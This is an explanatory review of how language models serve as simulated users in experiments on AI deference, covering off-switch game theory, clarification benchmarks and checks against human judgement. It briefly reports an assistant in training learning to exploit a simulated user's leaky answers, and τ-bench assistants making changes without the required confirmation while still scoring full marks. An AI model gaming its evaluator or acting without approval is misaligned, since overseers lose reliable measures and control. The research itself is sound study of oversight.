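# Language models as simulated users in experiments on AI deference

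## How a language model plays the user

A simulated user is a language model that produces the user's side of a conversation. Researchers use one to study how an AI assistant deals with a person without recruiting a person for every run. They give the model a description of a person with a goal, while the assistant sees only that person's request. The two exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation, and a program or another language model then scores what the assistant did.

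Experiments on deference often use a language model as the simulated user. Deference means that an assistant leaves a decision to a person, whether by asking, waiting for approval, or accepting correction or shutdown. Its most common form is clarification, in which the assistant asks what the user wants before acting. Deference can't be tested on an assistant alone, because the result also depends on the user's behaviour. A question helps only if the answer is right, and a correction arrives only if somebody notices the mistake. When a language model plays the user, there is also the problem of transfer, which is whether a result found with simulated users holds with real people. Most direct comparisons of simulated and real users come from customer service, chat and clarification tasks, not from tests in which a user vetoes an action or shuts the assistant down, so applying them to those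 cases requires inference.

The usual formal picture is the assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant share one objective that only the person knows. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt it to conversation. Write θ for the user's intent. The user speaks first, the two take turns, and at each step both collect the same reward:

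R = G(s, θ) − C

G measures how well the state s fits the intent, and it counts only at the end of the conversation. C is the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and getting the wrong help. The assistant never observes θ, so it has a reason to ask questions and update its estimate from the answers, but each question adds to C, which discourages it from asking about everything. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from having an answer before acting, and it shrinks as the answers become less reliable. In an experiment, θ is the hidden goal, meaning the objective or preferences that the researcher gives to the real or simulated user and withholds from the assistant.

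### The parts of an experiment

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) about making breakfast. An assistant in a text-only simulated house cooks what the user requested and may ask questions along the way. The design is typical enough to use for an invented example. Suppose the user asks for cereal, and the hidden goal contains two preferences, non-dairy milk and fresh fruit on top.

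| Party | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | The request, both preferences, a list of everything in the house, the assistant's actions and questions so far | The scoring code |
| Assistant | The request, the rooms and furniture, a list of possible actions, whatever it finds by searching, the user's answers | Both preferences |
| Judge | The record of the assistant's actions, and one check per preference | Any report of how the conversation went for the user |

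Patel and colleagues wrote the simulated users' hidden goals by hand. Their 16 personas have an average of 14.25 preferences each, of which about 5.5 apply to any one task. Some preferences are simple, like the one about milk. Others depend on circumstances (use the espresso machine if there is one, otherwise make pour-over coffee) or specify an order (pour the milk into the bowl before the cereal).

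A prompted simulator is an ordinary assistant model given written instructions, the prompt, to play the user. The prompt contains the user's preferences and asks for short answers in the first person. A trained simulator is instead a model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on messages written by real users. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds. In its basic definition, the simulator draws the user's next message uₜ from a probability distribution P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and Ψ is the description of the person. In a prompted simulator, Ψ has to include everything that distinguishes this user from any other.

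The prompt also specifies what the simulated user may reveal. In ADAPT, the simulated user must answer direct questions about preferences, but if asked where something is, it must tell the assistant to search. If the preferences leave a choice open, it picks something and adds that the user is flexible. It replies only when the assistant asks a question. In the cereal episode, the assistant finds whole milk and almond milk in the fridge and asks which one the user would like. The simulated user answers that it prefers plant-based milk, but does not mention fruit because the question was about milk.

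The experiment's result depends heavily on this rule. If the simulated user had stated both preferences at the start, the assistant would have gained nothing by asking questions, and an assistant that never asks would have looked as good as one that does. If the simulated user had given vague or wrong answers, asking would have seemed useless. In either case, the finding about clarification would have been an artifact of one paragraph in the simulated user's prompt.

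The rule for ending a conversation can change how useful it is for the assistant to ask questions. In ADAPT, the assistant ends the episode by declaring the task done. If our assistant pours the almond milk, serves the bowl and declares itself finished, the simulated user has no chance to point out the missing fruit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two rules in a separate test built on ambiguous questions. Under one, the assistant's first answer was final. Under the other, the simulated user could accept the answer or correct it and continue. Their own assistant, running on a small Llama model, needed fewer clarifications in total (questions and corrections together) when corrections were allowed, because a correction afterwards often worked as well as a question beforehand. Every other method they compared on that model clarified more.

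The last component is the judge. For each preference, Patel and colleagues wrote a short Python function that returns satisfied, violated or inapplicable, and the score is the number satisfied divided by the number satisfied or violated. The cereal episode scores one out of two. If the assistant had failed to make cereal, both preferences would have counted as violated, so the score depends on the assistant's ability to cook as well as its knowledge of what the user wants. The effect of cooking ability is substantial, since an assistant that received the whole preference list in advance still satisfied only 65.5% of preferences. An assistant that never asked questions satisfied about 28%, and one that asked before every action reached about 51%, with about 22 questions per breakfast. The gap between 51% and 100% therefore shouldn't be interpreted as a failure to ask.

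### Three jobs for a language model

The judge in ADAPT is ordinary code, but in other experiments it is often another language model. Accounts of "LLM simulation" get confused here because language models can fill different roles in a single experiment. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes producing the user's turns from rating the assistant. A language model can also be part of the assistant, serving as its model of the user.

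The question-answering test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues contains all three. One model plays the user and holds the true intent. Another, GPT-4o-mini, compares the assistant's final answer with a reference answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. The assistant, REVOIR, has its own user model. It drafts five guesses at the user's intent, weights them by their fit with the conversation, proposes questions, and simulates the replies that users with those intents would give. It uses these replies to estimate the value of information, and asks only if asking, after a penalty for asking, beats acting at once. The team deliberately made this internal user model different from the external simulated user, so that the assistant would not be predicting its user with an exact copy, an advantage that no assistant has with a person.

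The term "simulated user" refers only to the model that produces the user's turns. If that model behaves unlike a person, the assistant has been interacting with an unrealistic user, and the score will not show it. A bad rating model gives a good conversation the wrong score. A bad internal user model leads the assistant to ask poor questions, but that is a fault of the assistant, and a sound experiment will catch it. The simulated user and the rating model therefore need separate checks against human judgement. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' checks, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the rating model about answer quality in 41 of 57.

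### Before language models

Simulated users predate chatbots that can hold a conversation. Zhou and colleagues trace them to rule-based and statistical programs that dialogue researchers used to tune a system's policy, meaning its rule for what to say next. By 2006 there was enough work on the statistical kind to fill a survey. A system that learns its policy by trial and error needs a very large number of conversations, which a program could supply. A simple simulator could hold its goal as a set of fields, such as a destination and a date, and use rules or estimated probabilities to choose which field to supply next, without having to write sentences.

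Ni and colleagues note that earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data for training and each worked for only one form of recommendation. Prompting a language model removed both limits, since a researcher can now describe a user in a paragraph and have a working simulator the same day. Zhou and colleagues list customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the fields that use these simulators.

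The author of a rule-based simulator, however, could state exactly when it would disclose a fact, whereas someone writing a prompt can only request that behaviour. A statistical simulator's behaviour was derived from records of users. A prompted simulator is attractive because it needs no such records, but as a result nothing in its construction connects its behaviour to that of the people it represents.

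### The τ-bench protocol

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) brought the prompted simulator into customer service, and several later comparisons with real people reuse its set-up. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returning or exchanging an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. The assistant acts as a customer-service agent and receives a document of company rules, along with software tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. The simulated user, originally a version of GPT-4, receives a written instruction, which the assistant cannot see, and the conversation so far, excluding the assistant's tool calls.

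One retail instruction describes a customer named Mei Davis who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The simulated user opens with a request, the assistant replies or uses a tool, and the episode runs until the simulated user sends a fixed stop marker. The assistant may take at most 30 actions.

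The assistant earns a reward of 1 if it passes two checks, and 0 otherwise. The final database must be identical to the one correct outcome, and the assistant's messages must contain the facts the customer needed (for Mei Davis, the two sums of money). The simulated user's instruction therefore has to settle every choice in advance, which real customers seldom do. If the instruction left the payment method open, the simulated user might name a different card on each run, and the databases would no longer match. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo as the assistant, inspected the tasks with low or zero success, and rewrote instructions until they found no ambiguity left.

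The simulated user words its messages differently each time, so repeating a task tests the assistant's consistency. The benchmark measures this with pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. An assistant that succeeds in four runs out of five has a pass^1 of 0.8. Six of the ten possible pairs of those runs contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 0.6. GPT-4o, the strongest assistant in the original 2024 tests, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts.

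The τ-bench retail policy requires the assistant to list the details of any consequential change and get an explicit yes before making it. But the score depends only on the database and the facts in the messages, so an assistant that returns the right bottle without asking gets full marks, as Yao and colleagues point out. When they deleted the entire policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, compared with 22.4 in the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess. A high τ-bench score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant waits for permission. Checking whether it does would require reading the transcripts.

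Yao and colleagues also checked whether the simulated user distorts the test results. They compared four ways of running it, read 50 failed airline conversations for each, and attributed 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulated user. This suggests that the simulated user rarely causes the assistant to fail. Because they sampled only failures, they could not tell how often the assistant succeeds because the simulated user makes its work too easy.

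According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous descriptions. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that invalid tasks remain even after revisions. It also describes a newer telecom domain in which the simulated user has tools too, so the assistant must talk the user through repairing a phone. Faulty tasks affect absolute scores more than they affect comparisons that keep the tasks fixed and change only the simulated user.

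τ-bench is useful for that kind of comparison because a researcher can replace the simulated user with a person and keep the assistant, the tasks and the judge the same. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 retail tasks and participants in four countries, and Zhou and colleagues did it with all 165 tasks and 451 participants in the United States. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality cues from the instructions for both simulated and human users. They told participants to complete every request, to invent nothing beyond the instructions, and otherwise to converse as they normally would. Participants in both studies were given the same kind of hidden goal as the language model, rather than pursuing goals of their own.

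## Why the person's answers decide whether deference pays

In most benchmarks, a flawed simulated user does limited damage. If it words requests oddly or gives up too soon, every assistant faces the same flaw, so their ranking may not change. Experiments on deference are more vulnerable because they compare an assistant that relies on the user's response with one that acts without it. A flaw in the response changes only the first assistant's score. A large enough flaw reverses the result, and simple mathematics shows how large it has to be.

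### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. It is an assistance game with a single decision. A robot is considering a plan that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can:

- act at once, which yields U (disabling the off switch counts as acting);
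- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the plan and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

A rational person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without the person, the robot must make one choice for all cases, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive.

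Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.7. The extra 0.3 comes entirely from the bad plans that the person stops, since the model includes no reward for obedience itself. If the person tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to ignore them.

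### When the person makes mistakes

If the person chooses wrongly at a rate e, for good and bad plans alike, waiting is worth 0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e, or 0.7 − e. This beats acting alone only if e is below 0.3. With a person who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6. At 40%, it is worth 0.3, less than the 0.4 the robot would get by acting alone.

The calculation is a special case of a theorem by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, which covers any distribution of U and allows different error rates for good and bad plans. (The theorem as printed has a wrong subscript in its last term, but the proof has the right one.) In the example, the gain from waiting rather than acting is

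0.3 × (share of bad plans stopped) − 0.7 × (share of good plans stopped)

A person who approves everything stops no plans, so deferring to them gains nothing. A simulated user that agrees to whatever the assistant proposes therefore makes offering a veto look worthless, however well the assistant chooses when to offer one.

The better the assistant's plans, the fewer mistakes the person can make before deferring becomes worse than acting. If 95% of the robot's plans are good and the stakes are still +1 and −1, waiting is better than acting only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a person who wrongly stops 10% of good plans. If this person also stops every bad plan, waiting is worth 0.63 to the first robot and acting is worth 0.4. For the 95% robot, waiting is worth 0.855 and acting is worth 0.90. Freedman and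 Gleave expect such mistakes to become more common as plans get longer and harder to evaluate.

High stakes have the opposite effect. If a bad plan does 10 units of harm instead of 1, the robot that is 95% sure its plan is good should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. So an error rate that would reverse the result of an experiment on routine requests might make little difference in an experiment on preventing disasters.

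A single error rate is also a crude description of a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" person instead, who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person allows a plan with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β = 0 means no errors and a very large β means a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

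Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when approvals closely follow the quality of the plan and the robot is unsure of that quality. The second is what the robot would lose if the overrulings were random. In the paper's example of the second term being larger, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

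Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive similar results for a person who compares options with random noise and so often misjudges near ties. They object to the version by Wängberg and colleagues because it treats an erring person as someone trying to minimise their own utility, which is an odd way to model a mistake. The disagreement matters for building a simulated user because two simulated users with the same overall error rate will give different results if one misjudges trivial plans and the other misjudges disastrous ones.

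*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn the person's preferences from them. The paper proves that always obeying is the best policy if and only if the person is rational. If the person isn't, a robot with a sound model of them does better by sometimes disobeying. So in an experiment where the simulated user never gives a mistaken order, no assistant can do better than one that always obeys, and the experiment can't test whether an assistant recognises mistaken orders.

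Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. Running code for the older system has a mild outcome at worst, but code for the newer system can crash the computer. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's expected payoff is 1. If it waits only with code for the newer system and runs the other code immediately, the expected payoff is 7/4. The value of deferring to a simulated user therefore depends on what the researcher lets it see, as well as on its error rate.

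These theorems about idealised people give good reason to think the value of a veto depends on the quality of the person's response, but they don't show how often real people would stop a good plan or approve a bad one.

### A clarification example

Most experiments with simulated users test questions rather than vetoes, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a user has one of two goals, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The right action scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. An assistant that acts on its best guess scores 0.6 on average. One that asks and follows the answer scores q − 0.1 on average, where q is the share of answers that point to the user's actual goal (one minus the answer error rate). The gain from asking is therefore q − 0.7. This assumes q is above 0.6, since below that the assistant would do better to ignore the answer.

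| Simulated user's answers | Score when asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 98% accurate | 0.88 | +0.28 |
| 75% accurate | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 65% accurate | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 80% accurate, but 30% of questions get no answer | 0.64 | +0.04 |

In the last row, every question lowers the assistant's score, and the assistant falls back on its guess when no answer comes. If the user had answered every question, the gain from asking would have been 0.10. The score for acting at once is 0.6 in every row. Only the simulated user differs between rows, yet the results shift from strong support for asking to mild evidence against it. A researcher who has not measured how accurately people answer can't tell which row describes real people.

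A simulated user doesn't get tired of answering, so the researcher has to choose how much to penalize each question. In the breakfast tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, because the methods they were comparing against had no such penalty. Researchers can ask human users about the burden directly. Zhou and colleagues asked their τ-bench participants whether the assistant asked too few or too many clarifying questions, and how much effort the answers took.

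Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, test fairly directly how much accurate answers matter. They trained an assistant to ask about ambiguous questions on financial tables, then repeated the training with different models as the simulated user, each given the same description of the user's intent. In a hand check of eight ambiguous cases, a model with 7 billion parameters gave an answer consistent with the intent every time, while one with 3 billion did so once. In one case, the user meant the first to second quarter, but the smaller model answered "Fiscal Year 2019" when asked which period was intended.

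With the 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the assistant asked for clarification on about 86% of ambiguous questions and, where it had asked, scored 0.752 for word overlap with the correct answer. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it asked on about 46% and scored 0.536. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the lower score could reflect worse training, worse answers during testing, or both. Still, with the same assistant method and tasks, a weaker simulated user roughly halved how often the assistant asked when it should have.

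A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, because real assistants often just do what the answer says. In theory, an assistant that gave each answer its proper weight would never lose by hearing one, apart from the time and effort of asking. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a computer on behalf of varied simulated users, found that 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the other runs in which the assistant asked something. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

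In a clearer case from the benchmark, the assistant asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024. All four runs failed. With the original request, the assistant asked nothing and passed. The question was sensible, but the scores make it look like a mistake because the simulated users made up the answer.

### Two directions of bias

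A simulated user that answers too accurately and too willingly can make asking look more useful than it is. Suppose a simulator whose prompt states its goal answers with 98% accuracy, while the people it represents would answer with 75% accuracy. The experiment would then show a gain of 0.28 from asking, when the gain with those people would be 0.05.

The opposite bias arises when simulated users state their goals without being asked. If half of them do so in the opening message, a sensible assistant asks only the other half, and the average gain falls from 0.28 to 0.14. The two biases can partly cancel out, which makes them hard to spot. Users who volunteer nothing and answer with 84% accuracy would also produce an average gain of 0.14, so a believable overall figure is no evidence that the simulated users behaved realistically.

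Simulated users seem to volunteer information often. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for controlling simulated users, found that with existing simulators in retail and booking tasks, between 48.1% and 60.6% of an assistant's successes came from conversations in which the simulated user had broken its own rules. Many of the violations, such as disclosing key information early or giving in when the assistant struggled, made the assistant's work easier. The assistant might have succeeded anyway, so the figures don't show how many of these successes would have been failures with a better simulator.

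An assistant in training can learn to exploit a simulated user that gives away information too easily. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that its cooperative simulated user treated vague questions, such as whether it had anything to add, as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. The assistant soon learned to ask little besides such questions, and the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

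Strict rules are now a common remedy. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) forbids its simulated user to volunteer anything. If a broad question touches on several hidden facts but matches only one, the simulated user reveals only that one. Li and colleagues told theirs to answer only what was asked and to respond to vague questions by asking for something more specific. Simulated users don't always follow such instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of a simulated user told to give one detail at a time, covering 667 of its answers to each of two trained assistants. It gave two or more hidden details in 31% of answers to one assistant and 20% to the other. But it rarely strayed from the topic of the question, so the assistants mostly learned the details by asking about relevant topics.

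A strict rule meant to stop the simulated user from hiding the need to ask can also exaggerate that need. A person asked "any requirements for your meal?" may well list three things at once. A simulated user that gives only one fact per question forces the assistant to ask three times, and makes broad questions look worse than they would be with that person.

Researchers also can't count on a general quality score to reveal these faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users that were working with assistants on projects such as apps and documents. The faults included approving broken work and stating requirements at the start that would otherwise have come up later. None of the four existing evaluation methods they tested caught more than six of the ten, and some overall scores were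 higher for simulated users told to accept broken work. Approving a broken app is not the same as approving a dangerous plan, but both are failures to reject something bad, and in the off-switch game that failure makes the person's veto useless.

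## The case for simulated users

Despite these faults, simulated users have one great advantage over human participants, which is that the researcher writes their goals and so knows them exactly. When a real customer accepts an assistant's answer, the researcher can't easily tell whether the answer was right or the customer missed a mistake. With a simulated user, the researcher can check the outcome directly against the written goal.

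Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, studied how coding assistants handle incomplete requests. They took complete bug reports and removed details themselves, because nobody had verified complete versions of the reports that real developers had left vague. Without a complete version, they couldn't have shown that an assistant fixed a bug because of the answer to its question. A known goal also lets researchers give the assistant that goal at the start and measure how well it does when it doesn't need to ask.

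Researchers can also test many assistants with the same simulated user, which starts each conversation afresh. A person who had already discussed a choice with one assistant would bring that thinking to the next conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the simulator's model, prompts and settings fixed for every assistant it tests. The conversations still diverge because the user responds to what each assistant writes, but the user's goal and instructions stay the same.

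Researchers can also change one feature of a simulated user and keep the rest the same. They can make the user ignore a fifth of the questions, or allow it to correct the assistant, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. Human participants differ in patience, knowledge and mood, so a similar comparison needs many more of them.

Finally, a bad assistant harms nobody when its users are simulated. An experiment on whether assistants wait for approval before deleting files will include some that don't wait, and nobody should test those on a participant's own files. This argument is strongest for tests of vetoes and shutdown, but the main experiments supporting simulation test only questions and corrections.

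### Two earlier experiments

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used simulated users to train a model to ask better questions. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas, and the team combined them with 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, to get 25,500 pairs of a persona and a request. Three models had separate roles:

- The Questioner, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, saw only the request and could ask up to three questions.
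- The Roleplayer, the larger Mixtral model, answered as the persona.
- The Oracle, GPT-4, saw the request and the persona, and wrote an ideal response.

For each training pair, the Questioner and Roleplayer held ten conversations. The team kept the conversation after which the original Questioner gave the Oracle's response the highest probability, then fine-tuned the Questioner on the questions in it. They also trained it on its own final responses, because a version trained on questions alone lost the ability to answer. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks.

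Each round used 250 requests, 50 personas and ten conversations per pair, for a total of 125,000 conversations. Few teams could pay people to hold that many. The team also ran a control in which a different, randomly chosen persona answered the questions, which would be awkward to do with real users. The Oracle's response became much less probable, so the original answers had been supplying information about the particular user as well as generally useful detail. But language models played the user, wrote the ideal response and judged the result, so the 72% doesn't show that any person would have preferred the trained model.

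Ambig-SWE applies the same idea to harder work. It uses 500 real reports from Python projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a later study of clarification in coding, notes that researchers often choose software tasks because they have rich specifications and their success can be verified. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten each report to just the general problem, then ran coding assistants in three settings. The assistant received the complete report in the Full setting and only the short one in the Hidden setting. In the Interaction setting, it received the short report but could question a simulated user who held the complete one. GPT-4o also played this user, with instructions to say "I don't have that information" if unsure.

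All six models resolved more reports in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate in the Interaction setting was 89% of its rate in the Full setting, while Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%. But the prompt in this test required the assistant to ask questions. In a separate test where asking was optional, most of the models failed to tell complete reports from vague ones. With the mildest encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, even with a prompt stating that success depended on having all the relevant information.

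Answers helped every model, but most models were bad at recognising when they needed them. Keeping the user fixed made these two findings easier to separate than they would have been with real users, some of whom would have answered badly.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that the goal of their simulated user "is not to simulate real users" but to supply information in a controlled way, and they warn that real users may be less cooperative. This is probably the most defensible version of the case for simulation, because it limits the result to how much asking helps when someone answers accurately from the complete report. That condition is demanding, since the simulated user even knew which files needed changing, which a person reporting a bug often wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved about 60% of the reports where it obtained this information and 38% of the others, though the two groups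 may differ in other ways.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

The most developed example of this approach is REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a procedure by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. It runs on an ordinary language model without further training.

In the conversational assistance game, the user starts with a request and can later answer a question, correct the assistant or end the conversation. The assistant can ask a question or act. To turn this into a problem the assistant can solve, the researcher fixes the user's policy, which is the probability that a user with intent θ sends each message. The assistant must then plan without seeing θ, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The resulting plan is optimal only for a user who follows that policy, so even in theory the result depends on how realistic the user model is.

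In principle, the assistant gives each possible intent a weight, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every message:

new weight of θ ∝ old weight of θ × probability that a user with intent θ would send this message

There are far too many possible intents to list. In the question-answering test, REVOIR prompts a language model for five guesses, θ₁ to θ₅. Another prompt scores each guess from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the scores into weights w₁ to w₅ that add up to 1. If the assistant's first answer is final, the value of acting is

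V(act) = Σ wᵢ G(a, θᵢ) − C(a)

Here a is a draft answer, G is a model's estimate of how well it serves the intent, and C is the cost to the user of reading it. To value a question, REVOIR simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and estimates the value of acting on it. Then

V(ask) = average value of acting after the reply − C(question) − C(reply)

REVOIR does this for five candidate questions. It asks the best one if that has a higher value than acting immediately, and otherwise it acts. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

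For example, one question in the test set is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film, and Richard Attenborough did in the 1994 remake. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the original and 0.4 for the remake, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking which film the user means subtracts 0.1. Answering without asking has an expected score of 0.6, and asking first has an expected score of 0.9, so REVOIR asks.

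Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, also with a penalty of 0.1. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight, which is 0.4 here. Acting is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so REVOIR answers "Edmund Gwenn" and waits for any correction.

That choice assumes the user notices every wrong answer. If the user notices only half of them, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78, and asking is again the better choice.

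### How well REVOIR did

The question-answering test uses CondAmbigQA, 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several valid meanings. GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one of these meanings in mind. When the first answer was final and REVOIR ran on the smallest Llama model, it scored between 0.537 and 0.553 out of 1, asking between two and six questions on average. An assistant that answered immediately scored 0.495, and one that had the correct answer and only had to reword it scored 0.619. ReAct, which prompts an ordinary assistant to reason briefly before each step, scored 0.541 with about four questions. At this size, REVOIR's main advantage was that it could do about as well as ReAct with fewer questions. On a larger Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave more correct answers than ReAct.

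The range in REVOIR's scores comes from varying the penalty for conversation. Each message carried no penalty up to a word budget, then the penalty rose steadily to 1 at twice the budget. Doing this with people would require participants with seven levels of patience. But the budgets only changed REVOIR's calculation. The simulated user gave the same kind of one-sentence answers throughout, and never became annoyed or left. The results show how REVOIR responds to a stated penalty, but they don't test whether that penalty matches the burden people feel.

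Knowing the user's goal doesn't guarantee that a judge will score answers well either. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with its reasoning turned up, did better when it answered immediately than with any method that asked questions. For one film, it listed the actors from several versions, and the judge didn't penalise the extra names, though someone who wanted only one might have.

The breakfast tasks in ADAPT are harder because the assistant has to cook as well as ask. For these tasks, Patel and colleagues developed Reflection-DPO, a training method that depends on knowing the user's goal. A teacher model with the full list of preferences picks the next action, and a student model without the list picks its own. When the two actions differ, the student writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the question makes the teacher's action more likely, the student learns to ask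 it. A version trained only on the teacher's actions asked roughly one question per breakfast and satisfied about 17% of preferences, because the teacher never has to ask.

For these tasks, the best version of REVOIR keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, such as avoiding dairy. It estimates the value of acting by writing a plan, predicting the final state of the kitchen and checking this state against the preferences. It must ask all its questions before it starts cooking, whereas the methods that Patel and colleagues tested can ask while cooking.

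| Method | Preferences satisfied (familiar / new personas) | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained assistant | 34.7% / 34.3% | 2.3 |
| STaR-GATE training | 34.1% / 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% / 42.9% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% / 49.5% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% / 56.0% | 2.1 / 2.0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the policy fine-tuned with Reflection-DPO, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The examples are the complete preference lists of 12 personas. For familiar personas, they include the test user's own list, so the 56% for unfamiliar personas is the fairer figure. Without examples, REVOIR still led by about seven percentage points. REVOIR asked fewer questions partly because Reflection-DPO's training didn't penalize asking.

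### Would people have answered the same way?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user's judgments from the question-answering test against those of people. Nine members of their university took part, and the team analyzed eight sets of responses. Each annotator read 20 finished conversations, along with what the user had meant and the clear question the user could have asked. The annotator then judged whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. Ten of the conversations were the same for everyone, and the team used the majority verdict for those.

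| | Simulated user accepted | Simulated user rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 64 | 10 |
| People rejected | 7 | 8 |

The simulated user agreed with people 72 times out of 89, but one that accepted every answer would have agreed 74 times, because people accepted most of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is about 0.37.

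Rejections matter most for deference because a correction or veto begins with one, but people upheld only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. In six of the other ten, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. The simulated user may have been right to reject those six, but it would then be better than people at catching mistakes, and REVOIR's decision to act first and wait for a correction would look safer in the simulation than it is. These numbers are too small to estimate how often people miss errors, but they give reason for concern.

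In the separate check on the rating model, its ratings matched the annotators' judgments on 41 of 57 pairs of answers, excluding another 39 pairs that the annotators called equally good.

No annotator answered a clarifying question or wrote a correction, so even perfect agreement about which answers to accept wouldn't show that people answer questions as the simulated user does. The annotators were also shown the intended meaning, so the check can't detect the effect of users being unsure what they want. The simulated user answered in one sentence from its background information, or replied "That is irrelevant." if that information didn't cover the question. To find out whether people would reply the same way, researchers would have to give them the same hidden goals and questions and compare the replies.

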